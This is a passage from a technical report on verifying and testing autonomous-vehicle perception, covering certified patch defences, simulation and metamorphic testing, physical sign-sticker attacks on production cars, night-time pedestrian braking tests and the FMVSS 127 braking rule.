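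This reasoning requires the classifier to label the image correctly under every pair of masks when there is no patch. Developers can check this on a labelled test image, and if it holds, no patch of the stated size can change the result. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), PatchCleanser reached 83.9% ordinary accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the image.

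On a 60 cm sign that fills the image, such a patch would be a sticker about 8.5 cm wide. The guarantee doesn't cover several stickers spread over a stop sign, like those of Eykholt and colleagues. It also doesn't cover a ring around the edge, like that of Ji and colleagues, because a mask that hid the whole ring would hide the sign too.

The amount of computation depends on the number of masks. With 36 masks, an undisputed image takes 36 runs of the classifier instead of one, and checking every pair of masks for a certificate takes another 630. That is much less computation than smoothing needs, but still a lot for a car with several cameras.

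*ObjectSeeker* (2022) applies masking to detectors, to stop patches from hiding objects. It draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image and covers everything on one side of each line in turn. Some of these masks cover the whole patch, and an ordinary detector can find the object in what remains. The software collects the boxes from all the masked images and removes redundant ones. For some objects, it can prove that no patch within the stated limits would hide them.

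A person holding a card in front of their chest is a difficult case because any mask of this kind that removes the card also removes much of the person. The detector may be left with only the head or the legs. The guarantee also covers only attacks that hide objects, so a patch could still make the detector report a person who isn't there.

### Defences without a proof

The best-known defence, adversarial training, comes with no certificate. During training, software attacks the network and then adjusts its weights so that it labels the attacked images correctly:

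$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d\in D} J\big(f_\theta(x+d),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $J$ is the loss and $D$ is the set of allowed changes. The software can't compute the inner maximum exactly, so it uses the worst change its attack finds. Cohen and colleagues call this method the most successful uncertified defence of its time, but point out that a tester can show only that a specific attack failed.

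A defence can also make an attack fail without making the model any safer. Suppose it rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before classification. Most tiny changes then have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary attack can't use it to choose which pixels to change. The images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by computing the gradient as if it weren't there. Testers call an attack adaptive if they design it around a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used such attacks to bypass thirteen published defences, even though the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks themselves.

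A network can withstand a standard attack and still be fooled, as the VNN-COMP set with hidden counterexamples shows. Its networks were trained so that a standard gradient attack would have trouble finding the harmful inputs, but in 2025 α,β-CROWN found one in all 50 cases. Because these networks are artificial, they don't show how often ordinary training hides harmful inputs by accident.

### What a certificate leaves out

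Fog changes pixels far more than any of these certificates allows. In the densest setting of Foggy Cityscapes, a pedestrian 40 m away keeps 45% of their contrast. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, if their coat is at 0.1 and the fog at 0.8, the coat appears in the image at about 0.49. That is a change of 98 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, while certificates for photographs typically cover changes of at most 8.

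Researchers could instead define the allowed set by a formula for fog. VNN-COMP has a similar benchmark for slanted handwritten digits, in which a second network generates the distorted images. In 2026, several tools solved all 72 of its cases. But a proof about fog would cover only fog that follows the formula. In the ACDC tests, training on synthetic fog gave no visible advantage in real fog, which is a reason to doubt that a proof about synthetic fog would hold for real fog.

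A certificate for a known traffic light also gives no information about types of signal missing from the training images. The classifier may mislabel such a signal, and the wrong label may be just as stable as a correct one.

A larger certified radius isn't always better, because the stated set can include images that should get a different label. In the example camera, a signal lens 100 m away is 3 pixels across and covers about 7 pixels. When the light changes from red to green, about 7 red values drop from 1 to 0 and about 7 green values rise from 0 to 1, a change of size $\sqrt{14}$, or about 3.7. A certificate with a radius of 4 for that image would prove that the classifier gives the same label whether the light is red or green.

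The infrared attack in *Invisible Reflections* often got past a certified defence without contradicting the theorem. Either the light changed more of the image than the certificate allowed, or the image had no certificate.

Each of these proofs covers only one model's output. The planner could still apply a correctly read light to the wrong lane, or brake too late for a pedestrian whom the detector found in every frame.

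### Why certificates are still useful

A correct certificate remains valid when someone invents a new attack, whereas an adversarially trained model might lose its apparent robustness. The 62.1% for PatchCleanser is a lower limit that holds against every patch within the stated size, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. PatchCleanser's ordinary accuracy is also close to that of undefended classifiers, so its main drawback is the extra computing time.

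The traffic-sign classifiers did well on ordinary test images, but failed attempts to prove them reliable showed how easily their labels change.

Verification works best when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has five inputs describing the aircraft's situation. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 of its cases within about two minutes per case, proving 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. Each proof covers a whole range of encounters rather than small variations on one recorded example. Nobody has a comparable description of every image a pedestrian could produce, so guarantees for cameras still have to start from individual photographs.

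## Simulation and automatically generated test cases

A robustness certificate covers small changes to one photograph, but many dangerous situations don't resemble any photograph testers have. Software can create new test cases by altering recorded images or simulating whole drives, far faster than people can label the results.

### Testing without labels

It can be hard to know the right answer for a new test case, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids it by comparing two outputs instead of judging one. For example, a tester may not know the ideal steering angle for a photograph of a road, but adding rain to the photograph should hardly change that angle. If the angle the neural network chooses changes a lot, at least one of its two answers is wrong. The comparison can't expose a mistake that is the same in both images.

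*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to three neural networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition for driving software. Each network computed a steering angle from camera images, and none controlled the brakes. The DeepTest tool altered the images in nine ways, such as changing their brightness, rotating them, or adding fog or rain with Photoshop filters.

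The tool chose combinations of changes by neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates. This copies ordinary software testing, in which engineers try to run every part of a program at least once. Starting from 100 photographs, the tool applied random pairs of changes and kept the images that activated new neurons, which in one case raised coverage from 46% to 88%. This may not have helped much to find faults, because coverage correlated strongly with the steering angle in only one of the three networks, and most of the faults came from plain fog, which the tool added without any search.

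A car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles, so the test allows some deviation:

$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta_{ti})^2\le\lambda\,\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the labelled angle for the original photograph, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the altered version, $\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's mean squared error on unaltered photographs, and $\lambda$ is the tolerance. The test therefore still needs one label per original photograph, but the same label can be used for any number of altered copies.

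### Were DeepTest's faults real?

With the tolerance $\lambda$ set to 5, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 faulty outputs. Of these, 4,112 came from a single network in fog and probably reflect one weakness counted once for every photograph. The total also depends heavily on $\lambda$. Their results add up to 39,690 faulty outputs with $\lambda$ = 1 and 3,464 with $\lambda$ = 10.

Most of the outputs counted as faults seem to have been wrong. By the paper's figures, at $\lambda$ = 5 the tool counts a fault only when that network's angle differs from the label by more than 12.5 degrees, half of the car's maximum. Tian and colleagues also reviewed the faults by hand and judged only 130, about 2%, to be false alarms, though they were checking their own tool and call the review subjective.

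The claim that many of the faults could lead to fatal crashes is much weaker, because the tests did not involve driving a real or simulated car. A wrong steering angle in a single frame hardly changes a car's course, while the same error over two seconds could take it off the road. The paper also does not show that a Photoshop filter resembles real fog. Retraining one network on some of the foggy images cut its squared error on the others from 0.18 to 0.10, but all the images had the same artificial fog.

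### Changing the light as well as the weather

*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests traffic light detectors with two kinds of relation. In the first, software adds snow to an image or overexposes it, and the detector should still report the same lights in the same places. In the second, software changes a light, and the detector's output should change to match. To turn a red light green, the software cuts it out, shifts its hue, flips it upside down so that the lit lens is at the bottom, and pastes it back. The second relation can catch a model that always reports the same colour.

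Across four detectors, the altered images lowered mean average precision by 39.8%. Retraining on such images then raised it by 67.5%, roughly to its original level. People judged 27.9% of the images unnatural, although Lu and colleagues report that these had little effect on the results. A bigger concern is that the relation does not always hold. If snow completely covers a light, a detector that reports no light is reading that image correctly, but the test counts it as an error.

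*AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to turn traffic rules into relations that the car's behaviour should satisfy. In one example, the test adds a red light at the roadside, and the car should slow down. The tester still has to make sure that the light applies to the car's lane, because otherwise the car would be right to carry on.

### Closing the loop

In closed-loop simulation, the vehicle's actions change the next camera image. The simulator renders an image, the driving software computes steering and braking, a physics model moves the car, and the simulator renders the view from the new position. A recorded drive continues in the same way whatever the software outputs.

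Closed-loop tests can show how small errors add up. A car at 50 km/h that heads one degree to the left of its lane drifts 24 cm every second and is 1.2 m off course after five seconds. On recorded images, the software would make the same one-degree error in every frame, but each new frame would show the car back in the middle of its lane. Closed-loop tests can also show that an error is harmless, for instance when a detector misses a distant pedestrian for three frames and the car still stops in time.

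### Searching for the worst moment to step out

*Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), a study of Apollo, points out that testers can't try every simulated scenario because each takes a few seconds to run. Even three parameters with 100 values each make a million combinations, which would take 58 days to run at five seconds apiece. Search methods use the results of earlier runs to choose which scenarios to run next.

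Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. *OpenSBT* (2023), a framework for such searches, varies three parameters in this kind of scene: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance between them when the pedestrian starts walking. The tester sets a range for each.

The search then needs an objective, a number that gets smaller as the scenario gets more dangerous. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes a search that minimises several at once, including the smallest distance between car and pedestrian during the run and the shortest time to collision. For a scenario $s$ in the allowed set $S$, these two are

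$$\min_{s\in S}\ \Big(\min_t d_s(t),\ \min_t \text{TTC}_s(t)\Big),$$

where $d_s(t)$ is the distance at time $t$ and $\text{TTC}_s(t)$ is the time until they would collide if neither changed course or speed.

The search method, a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II, starts with a set of random scenarios and simulates each one. It keeps those that no other scenario beats on every objective, combines their parameter values, changes some slightly at random, and simulates the new set. After many rounds, it outputs the most dangerous scenarios found, with the distance between car and pedestrian at every moment of each run.

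A simple calculation shows why the worst case isn't obvious. The earlier car is travelling at 50 km/h and brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s. The pedestrian walks at 5 km/h, covering 1 m behind the van and then 1.5 m in view before entering the car's path, which is 1.8 m wide. The last column assumes that the detector misses the pedestrian for half a second longer.

| Car's distance when the pedestrian starts walking | Detected at once | Detected 0.5 s late |
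|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Stops 9 m short | Stops 2 m short |
| 35 m | Stops 4 m short | Hits at 22 km/h |
| 28 m | Hits at 22 km/h | Hits at 42 km/h |
| 15 m | Passes first | Passes first |

The danger is greatest at middle distances, because a very close car passes before the pedestrian reaches its path. At 28 m, the car would hit the pedestrian even with perfect vision, so the fault is driving at 50 km/h past a parked van. Only the collision at 35 m results from the misreading. To find perception faults, a tester should therefore rerun each collision with the pedestrian's true position supplied to the planner.

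Some searches for test cases never test the camera software. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) did test it, by requiring a detector to find a jaywalking pedestrian in rendered images of a street with parked cars.

Standard tests use a few fixed versions of this scene. In one from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, a child-sized dummy emerges from behind a parked vehicle at 5 km/h. An EU regulation sets the same walking speed for tests of automated driving systems. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) allows for faster pedestrians, and a search can include them by widening its range of walking speeds.

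### Why a search can't give a crash rate

A collision in simulation shows that a failure exists in the simulator and under which conditions it occurs. It doesn't show how often those conditions arise on the road. If half the scenarios in the last round end in a collision, that mostly shows that the algorithm was good at finding collisions. The actual probability is

$$P(\text{collision})=\sum_{s}p(s)\,P(\text{collision}\mid s),$$

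and the search gives no information about $p(s)$, the share of real drives in which scenario $s$ occurs. Someone would have to measure how often people step out from behind vans 28 m ahead of a car at 50 km/h. Counting crashes on the road avoids the problem, but for fatal ones it takes hundreds of millions of kilometres. Like a failed attack, a search that finds no collision proves very little.

### Do simulated failures happen to real vehicles?

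Simulators can also misrepresent whether a vehicle would fail. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish false alarms, which are simulated failures that don't recur in reality, from false confidence, which occurs when a simulator misses a real failure because its conditions are too easy.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) describes an experiment in which both occurred. The researchers drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs with a simulated copy. They tested two driving systems, a neural network that steered from camera images and a system that found obstacles with lidar and planned a path around them. In one intermediate set-up, the real car moved on the track but its software received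 simulated sensor data. In another, called mixed reality, software inserted simulated objects into the car's real sensor data. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a collision or off the track.

| System and track | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy obstacles | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Camera, hard obstacles | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
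| Camera, new room | 3/3 | 0/3 | not tested | 3/3 |
| Lidar, easy obstacles | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Lidar, hard obstacles | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Lidar, new room | 0/3 | 0/3 | not tested | 0/3 |

Simulation matched reality in the three cases where nothing went wrong, but not in the other three. For the lidar system, the simulated sensor data were probably too clean to cause the errors seen on the real car, whose failures fell from four in eight runs to none when the planner received the true positions of the obstacles. The camera results are harder to explain. The network had learned from real images, so rendered ones may have confused it on the hard track, but that doesn't easily explain why it coped with rendered images of the new room.

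Mixed reality matched the real counts every time, but each case was run only three to eight times, with a model car. It also needs a real vehicle and a track, so it can't run thousands of scenarios overnight.

Another way to narrow the gap is to rebuild a real street from recorded images. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran the same driving system on a real route, in an ordinary simulator, and in one with reconstructed camera images. The reconstruction brought the car's path closer to the real one, but the result is preliminary because each setup had only three runs. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator can be good enough to test a planner but not to test perception. They also warned that compressing a model to fit the car's computer can change its behavior, so even a perfect simulator may give misleading results if it runs the uncompressed version.

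Evidence about whole drives is scarce. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, but only 34 reported a safety outcome such as collisions. The review covers peer-reviewed research, so companies may have better unpublished evidence.

### Generated worlds

Some developers now generate the simulated street with a world model, a neural network that produces the next camera images from earlier ones and the car's actions. The model can create scenes that no car has recorded.

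Waymo (2026), which operates robotaxis, has described a simulator built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. It produces both camera images and lidar readings. Engineers can change the car's route, the other road users and the traffic signals, and can use a written request to change the weather. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. The company claims that its scenes stay realistic on routes far from any recorded drive, where reconstructions break down. But in its announcement Waymo gives only demonstrations and doesn't report how often its car behaves the same way in a generated scene as in the real one, a comparison that would be hard to make for events as rare as meeting an elephant.

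Other developers have published figures, but none of them settle this question. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes feeding generated images to the company's own driving software, but its benchmark scores measure image quality. *ZYT-World* (2026) states that its measurements do not replace closed-loop tests. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) runs the same driving models in generated and reconstructed scenes, which can show whether the two simulators produce similar results but not whether those results match driving on real roads.

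If a simulator's video doesn't follow a steering command, it can't show what that command would have caused. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of two open world models, Vista and Epona. The models were commanded to perform eight kinds of manoeuvre, starting from 400 real clips, and a separate network identified which manoeuvre each generated video showed. Vista scored better for visual quality, but its videos showed the commanded manoeuvre only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% for guessing.

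Both models did poorly at starting and stopping, the manoeuvres that matter most at red lights and crossings. Vista's average position error stayed within half a lane width for only 1.6 s, and Epona's for 3.2 s. The emergency stop from 50 km/h in the earlier example takes about 2.5 s, so Vista's error would exceed half a lane width before the car stopped. Oefinger and colleagues could test only models with public weights, so these results don't apply to Waymo's model, which may follow commands much better. They argue that a generated world should count as safety evidence only after someone has measured how well its outcomes match real ones.

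## Tests of complete cars on tracks and roads

Testing a complete car removes the doubts about simulated sensors and generated video, because the car's own cameras film a real scene and its own software responds. But someone has to drive every run, so most conditions are tested only a few times. Manufacturers also keep their software closed, so testers have to guess why a car failed.

### Altered signs and four production cars

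Most of the sign attacks described earlier targeted models that researchers had downloaded or trained themselves. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three of them on cars sold to the public. All three use printed stickers to hide a real sign from a detector. RP2 is the later version of the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, SIB comes from the same 2019 work as the fake stop sign that Ma and colleagues used for comparison, and FTE dates from 2022. They were the only published sticker or poster attacks that had hidden signs, in physical tests, from models other than the ones used to compute them.

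Wang and colleagues had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each pattern on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars. They borrowed or rented four cars, which the paper calls C1 to C4. To keep the manufacturers anonymous, the paper lists five cars, one of which is a decoy: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both. With three attacks and two surrogates, these five pairs of car and sign give 30 combinations.

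For each combination, the researchers drove towards the sign three times from about 50 m away, at 5 mph (8 km/h), on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit as the car passed the sign. The tests measured what each car displayed, not whether it braked.

All four cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run. The attacks did much worse than their published transfer rates suggested:

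| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Success on C2's stop sign | Success on the other four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 3 runs (Faster R-CNN), 0 of 3 (YOLOv5) | 0 of 24 runs |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 3 runs (YOLOv5), 0 of 3 (Faster R-CNN) | 0 of 24 runs |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 24 runs |

Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, so the overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Neither successful attack could hide the speed limit sign from the same car. FTE failed in every test, although its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car with it. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because none of the inventors had released their code. Faulty copies are unlikely to explain the failures, however, because the rebuilt attacks performed about as well as the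 published ones, or better, on the original models.

Three runs per combination is very few. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same results, because no combination produced both successes and failures. That is plausible, since the car has many chances to detect the sign in each run, but an attack that works half the time would still fail in all three runs one time in eight. The combined result for C1, C3 and C4 is more reliable, because the attacks failed in all 54 runs with those cars.

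The paper also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is closer to an upper limit than a lower one, because it counts every sale by all five brands, including the one that the researchers didn't test, and assumes that all of a brand's models read signs the same way.

### Signs that stay in memory

While investigating why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues found that three of the cars keep a detected sign in memory. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did. Wang and colleagues use the term spatial memorisation for this behaviour, in which the software stores the sign's type and position until the car has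 passed it, however long that takes. Ordinary tracking typically drops a lost object within three seconds.

If a car's software stores the signs it detects, an attack that hides a sign must work at every moment when the software could store it, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to work only once. Suppose the camera records 20 frames on the approach and an attack has an independent 90% chance of working in each frame. It would hide a sign in all 20 frames with a probability of $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, but it would make the car detect a nonexistent sign in at least one frame with a probability of $1-0.1^{20}$, or almost 100%. Even with a 10% chance per frame, the car would detect a nonexistent sign on about 88% of approaches.

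This example is simpler than the paper's formula, and real frames are not independent, because successive frames show nearly the same picture. If all 20 frames succeeded or failed together, hiding and inventing would both work on 90% of approaches. Real approaches fall between this case and full independence.

Wang and colleagues divide the approach into longer pieces. If a model normally detects the sign from a distance $d$, the car drives at speed $v$, and the software needs a time $t$ to store a sign, then it has $m=d/(vt)$ chances to do so. The researchers measure the attack's success rate $f_i$ in each of $n$ distance ranges and compute

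$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{m/n}.$$

SysHA estimates how often an attack that hides a sign succeeds over a car's whole approach to it, and SysAA does the same for an attack that makes a sign appear. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, SysHA is 3.1% and SysAA is 96.9%, so two attacks with the same average score differ by 93.8 points. The paper's summary gives the gap as 93.8 points or more. A gap of 93.8 points is the largest possible with five chances, and it comes from the formula rather than from tests on cars. The gap can be wider with more chances, and is at most 50 points with two.

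The researchers then filmed printed versions of the attacks on stop signs outdoors, from 0 to 30 m, and computed SysHA for speeds of 25 to 35 mph. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Original model, average over distances | Original model, SysHA | Six other models, average over distances | Six other models, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
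| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

A hiding attack fails if it works poorly over even one range of distances. RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 m, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m. Inventing a sign was much easier as measured by SysAA. SIB's fake stop sign scored 87.6% on its original model and 64.2% on the others. On the original model, however, hiding had looked about three times as successful as inventing when results were averaged over distances. Another design, which nests one pattern inside another so that a fake sign works both near and far, raised the average by 22 points but SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

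Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it doesn't store signs, and C2, the only car the attacks fooled, does store them. Wang and colleagues say only that memory might be a major factor.

The slow driving probably helped the cars too. If a car needs one second to store a sign and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in any given second, the formula gives the attack a success rate of 79% over 30 m at 30 mph, but only 24% at 5 mph, because the slower car has six times as many chances to store the sign. Hiding a sign from the cars with memory may therefore be easier on a street than it was in the car park.

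SysHA also counts an attack as failed if the car detects the sign at all, however late. A car that brakes as in the earlier examples needs about 14.5 m to stop from 25 mph, so if it first detects a stop sign 7 m away, it will still cross the line. Late detection matters far more in a car that does its own braking than in one that only displays the sign on the dashboard.

Wang and colleagues did not show the four cars any fake signs, so their conclusion that inventing a sign is easier rests on the formula and on tests of public models. The success that Ma and colleagues report with fake signs on two production cars is consistent with this conclusion, as is older research. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, tested commercial driver assistance with projected "phantom" objects that lasted a split second. In three of the four cars in Wang and colleagues' later study,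 a sign visible for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, so a brief projection could have a lasting effect.

Before the tests on commercial cars, several of the same researchers had asked whether attacks on single models matter to driving, in the 2023 paper *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* The paper introduced SysAdv, a way of hiding stop signs designed for its effect on the whole system, but did not test it on a commercial car.

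### Braking for pedestrians by day and night

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. Tests of AEB cover the whole system, from camera to brakes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, drives cars at a pedestrian dummy and measures how much they slow down before reaching it.

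Pedestrian AEB clearly helps in daylight. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) found that cars with it had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it. Among the roughly 650 crashes with detailed records, the reduction was 32% in daylight and 33% on lit roads in the dark, but there was no difference on unlit roads at night. A modest benefit could go undetected in so few crashes, though track tests also showed worse performance in the dark. IIHS tested eight small SUVs from model years 2019 to 2022 on an unlit track. The seven that did not rely on radar alone generally fell from the top rating, "superior", to "advanced" with high beams and to "basic", two grades down, with low beams.

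Clothing that makes people easier for drivers to see can make matters worse. For IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. They varied its clothing and the lighting of the crosswalk, up to the federally recommended 20 lux. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it once. With low beams, the Honda and the Mazda reduced their speed by the following averages, in per cent:

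| Car and lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, unlit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| CX-5, unlit | 30 | 53 | 0 | 38 |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31 | 58 | 0 | 33 |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84 | 62 | 0 | 32 |

Neither car slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing. These strips help human drivers because their movement reveals a walking person. David Kidd, who ran the study, thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors, but the cause is unknown. A lack of pixels is unlikely to be the cause, because at 14.5 m, the distance a car needs to stop from 25 mph, an adult would be about 117 pixels tall in the example camera.

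With high beams, the reduction for a dummy in black on the unlit road rose from zero to 40% for the CR-V and from 30% to 68% for the CX-5. More street lighting didn't always help. At 20 lux, the CX-5 did better with black clothing than with white, the opposite of what a human driver would expect. IIHS's announcement doesn't give the number of runs behind each average, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but chance can't explain the zeros for the strips in all six rows.

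The collision rates of 84% and 88% cover deliberately varied conditions at night and include any contact, even at walking pace, so they are not estimates of how often these cars hit people. They do show that a good rating may be a poor guide to how a car performs when pedestrians wear other clothing. The CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, in IIHS's earlier night test, where the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers.

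Ratings have improved since. FenderBender's *Audi, BMW, Mazda, and Subaru Earn Top Safety Pick+ Awards* reports that the redesigned 2026 CX-5 earned "good", the top grade on the current scale, in a pedestrian test that now covers day and night. Equipment World's *The Safest Pickup Trucks of 2026* counted 45 models with the award that requires this grade. The grade doesn't show whether the new CX-5 brakes for someone wearing reflective strips, unless IIHS has changed the standard dummies' clothing since the 2025 study. Commercial vehicles are further behind. Jalopnik's *IIHS Launches New Attack In War To Make Heavy-Duty Trucks* lists pedestrian results for eleven vans and heavy pickups, six of which received "marginal" or "poor", the two lowest grades.

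### The American braking standard

IIHS ratings are voluntary, but in May 2024 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which requires AEB. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, new cars and light trucks must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). They must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for them automatically at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). The original deadline for most manufacturers is 1 September 2029.

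On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to 1 September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) describes the extension as a proposal, although the title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes it sound final.

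NHTSA bases the proposal partly on preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, which had trouble at high speeds and in low light. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says in Land Line's *NHTSA* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency fears that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and would then have to stop selling them.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large manufacturers, wants more than a delay. It sued in January 2025 to block the standard, and the court has put the case on hold. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, describes the group's argument that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology and its warning that cars built to meet it would brake erratically. Perez (2026), in *Feds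 Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary. Advocates finds it odd that the same government is speeding up the approval of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

The standard is more demanding than the clothing tests. With the same assumptions about braking, a car needs about 39 m to stop from 45 mph, compared with 14.5 m from 25 mph. At 39 m, an adult is only 44 pixels tall in the example camera's image, and the system must also work at night. The standard may still be achievable, since the preliminary tests show only that cars built more than four years before the original deadline were not ready. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year once in effect, so a delay will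 result in more deaths if manufacturers could have met the earlier date.

NHTSA (2025) postponed adding pedestrian braking to its federal new-car ratings from model year 2026 to 2027.

### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

Failures in the dark raise the question of whether cars should rely on cameras alone. Tesla is the best-known advocate of this approach. Supporters argue that people drive by sight, that roads are designed for it, and that extra sensors add cost and produce readings that conflict with the cameras. Opponents argue that cameras depend on light and have to infer distance, while radar and lidar emit their own signals and measure distance directly.

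Cars without radar have done well in some track tests. El Balad's *صدمة في اختبارات أمان 7 سيارات حديثة ونجاة 2 فقط* reports that Tesla's Model Y earned the top grade in all of IIHS's current crash-prevention tests. In the 2022 study, the Forester was one of two camera-only cars, and the CR-V combined a camera with radar. If the 2023 models kept those sensors, the Forester had no radar when it avoided almost every collision in the clothing tests, and the CR-V had radar when it hit the dummy in 84% of runs. But these tests took place in clear air, and Tesla crashes in poor visibility are a large part of the case against relying on cameras.

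The best track evidence for radar comes from tests of the eight SUVs. The Volkswagen Taos, which used only radar, did about as well in the dark as by day. The two best performers at night, the Toyota C-HR and the Ford Bronco Sport, both combined radar with a camera. But the Taos had the worst daytime result, and three other cars with both sensors did no better at night than the two with cameras alone. IIHS concluded that no single type of technology gave better results. The eight cars also differed in software, brakes and headlights, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of radar. A better test would run the same car with its radar on and off, using software tuned for each setup.

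How well a car detects pedestrians depends heavily on how its software combines the sensors. If a camera and a radar each miss 10% of pedestrians, and their errors are independent, a car that brakes when either sensor detects someone misses only 1%. A car that requires both to agree misses 19%, which is worse than either sensor alone. But requiring agreement prevents most false alarms. Land Line reports that truck drivers have complained of emergency braking for the shadow of an overpass or a guardrail on a bend. With simple rules like these, a second sensor can reduce missed pedestrians or false braking, but not both. More elaborate software can weigh each sensor's confidence, but it then depends on those confidence values being right. Sensor errors are also not fully independent, since dense fog, for instance, weakens both a camera image and a lidar signal.

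The same rule determines how much protection a second sensor gives against attacks. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have already spoofed or jammed cameras, lidar and radar separately. If a car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker must defeat both to hide a person but fool only one to cause needless braking. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the reverse is true. An attacker could also try to fool a camera and a lidar with a single object, since its surface pattern affects the camera image and its shape affects both. This is harder than printing a sticker because one design has to mislead two different models.

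The dispute matters much less for speed limits and traffic lights, which a car has to read by camera in any case.

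## Drones choosing where to land, and monitors that check them

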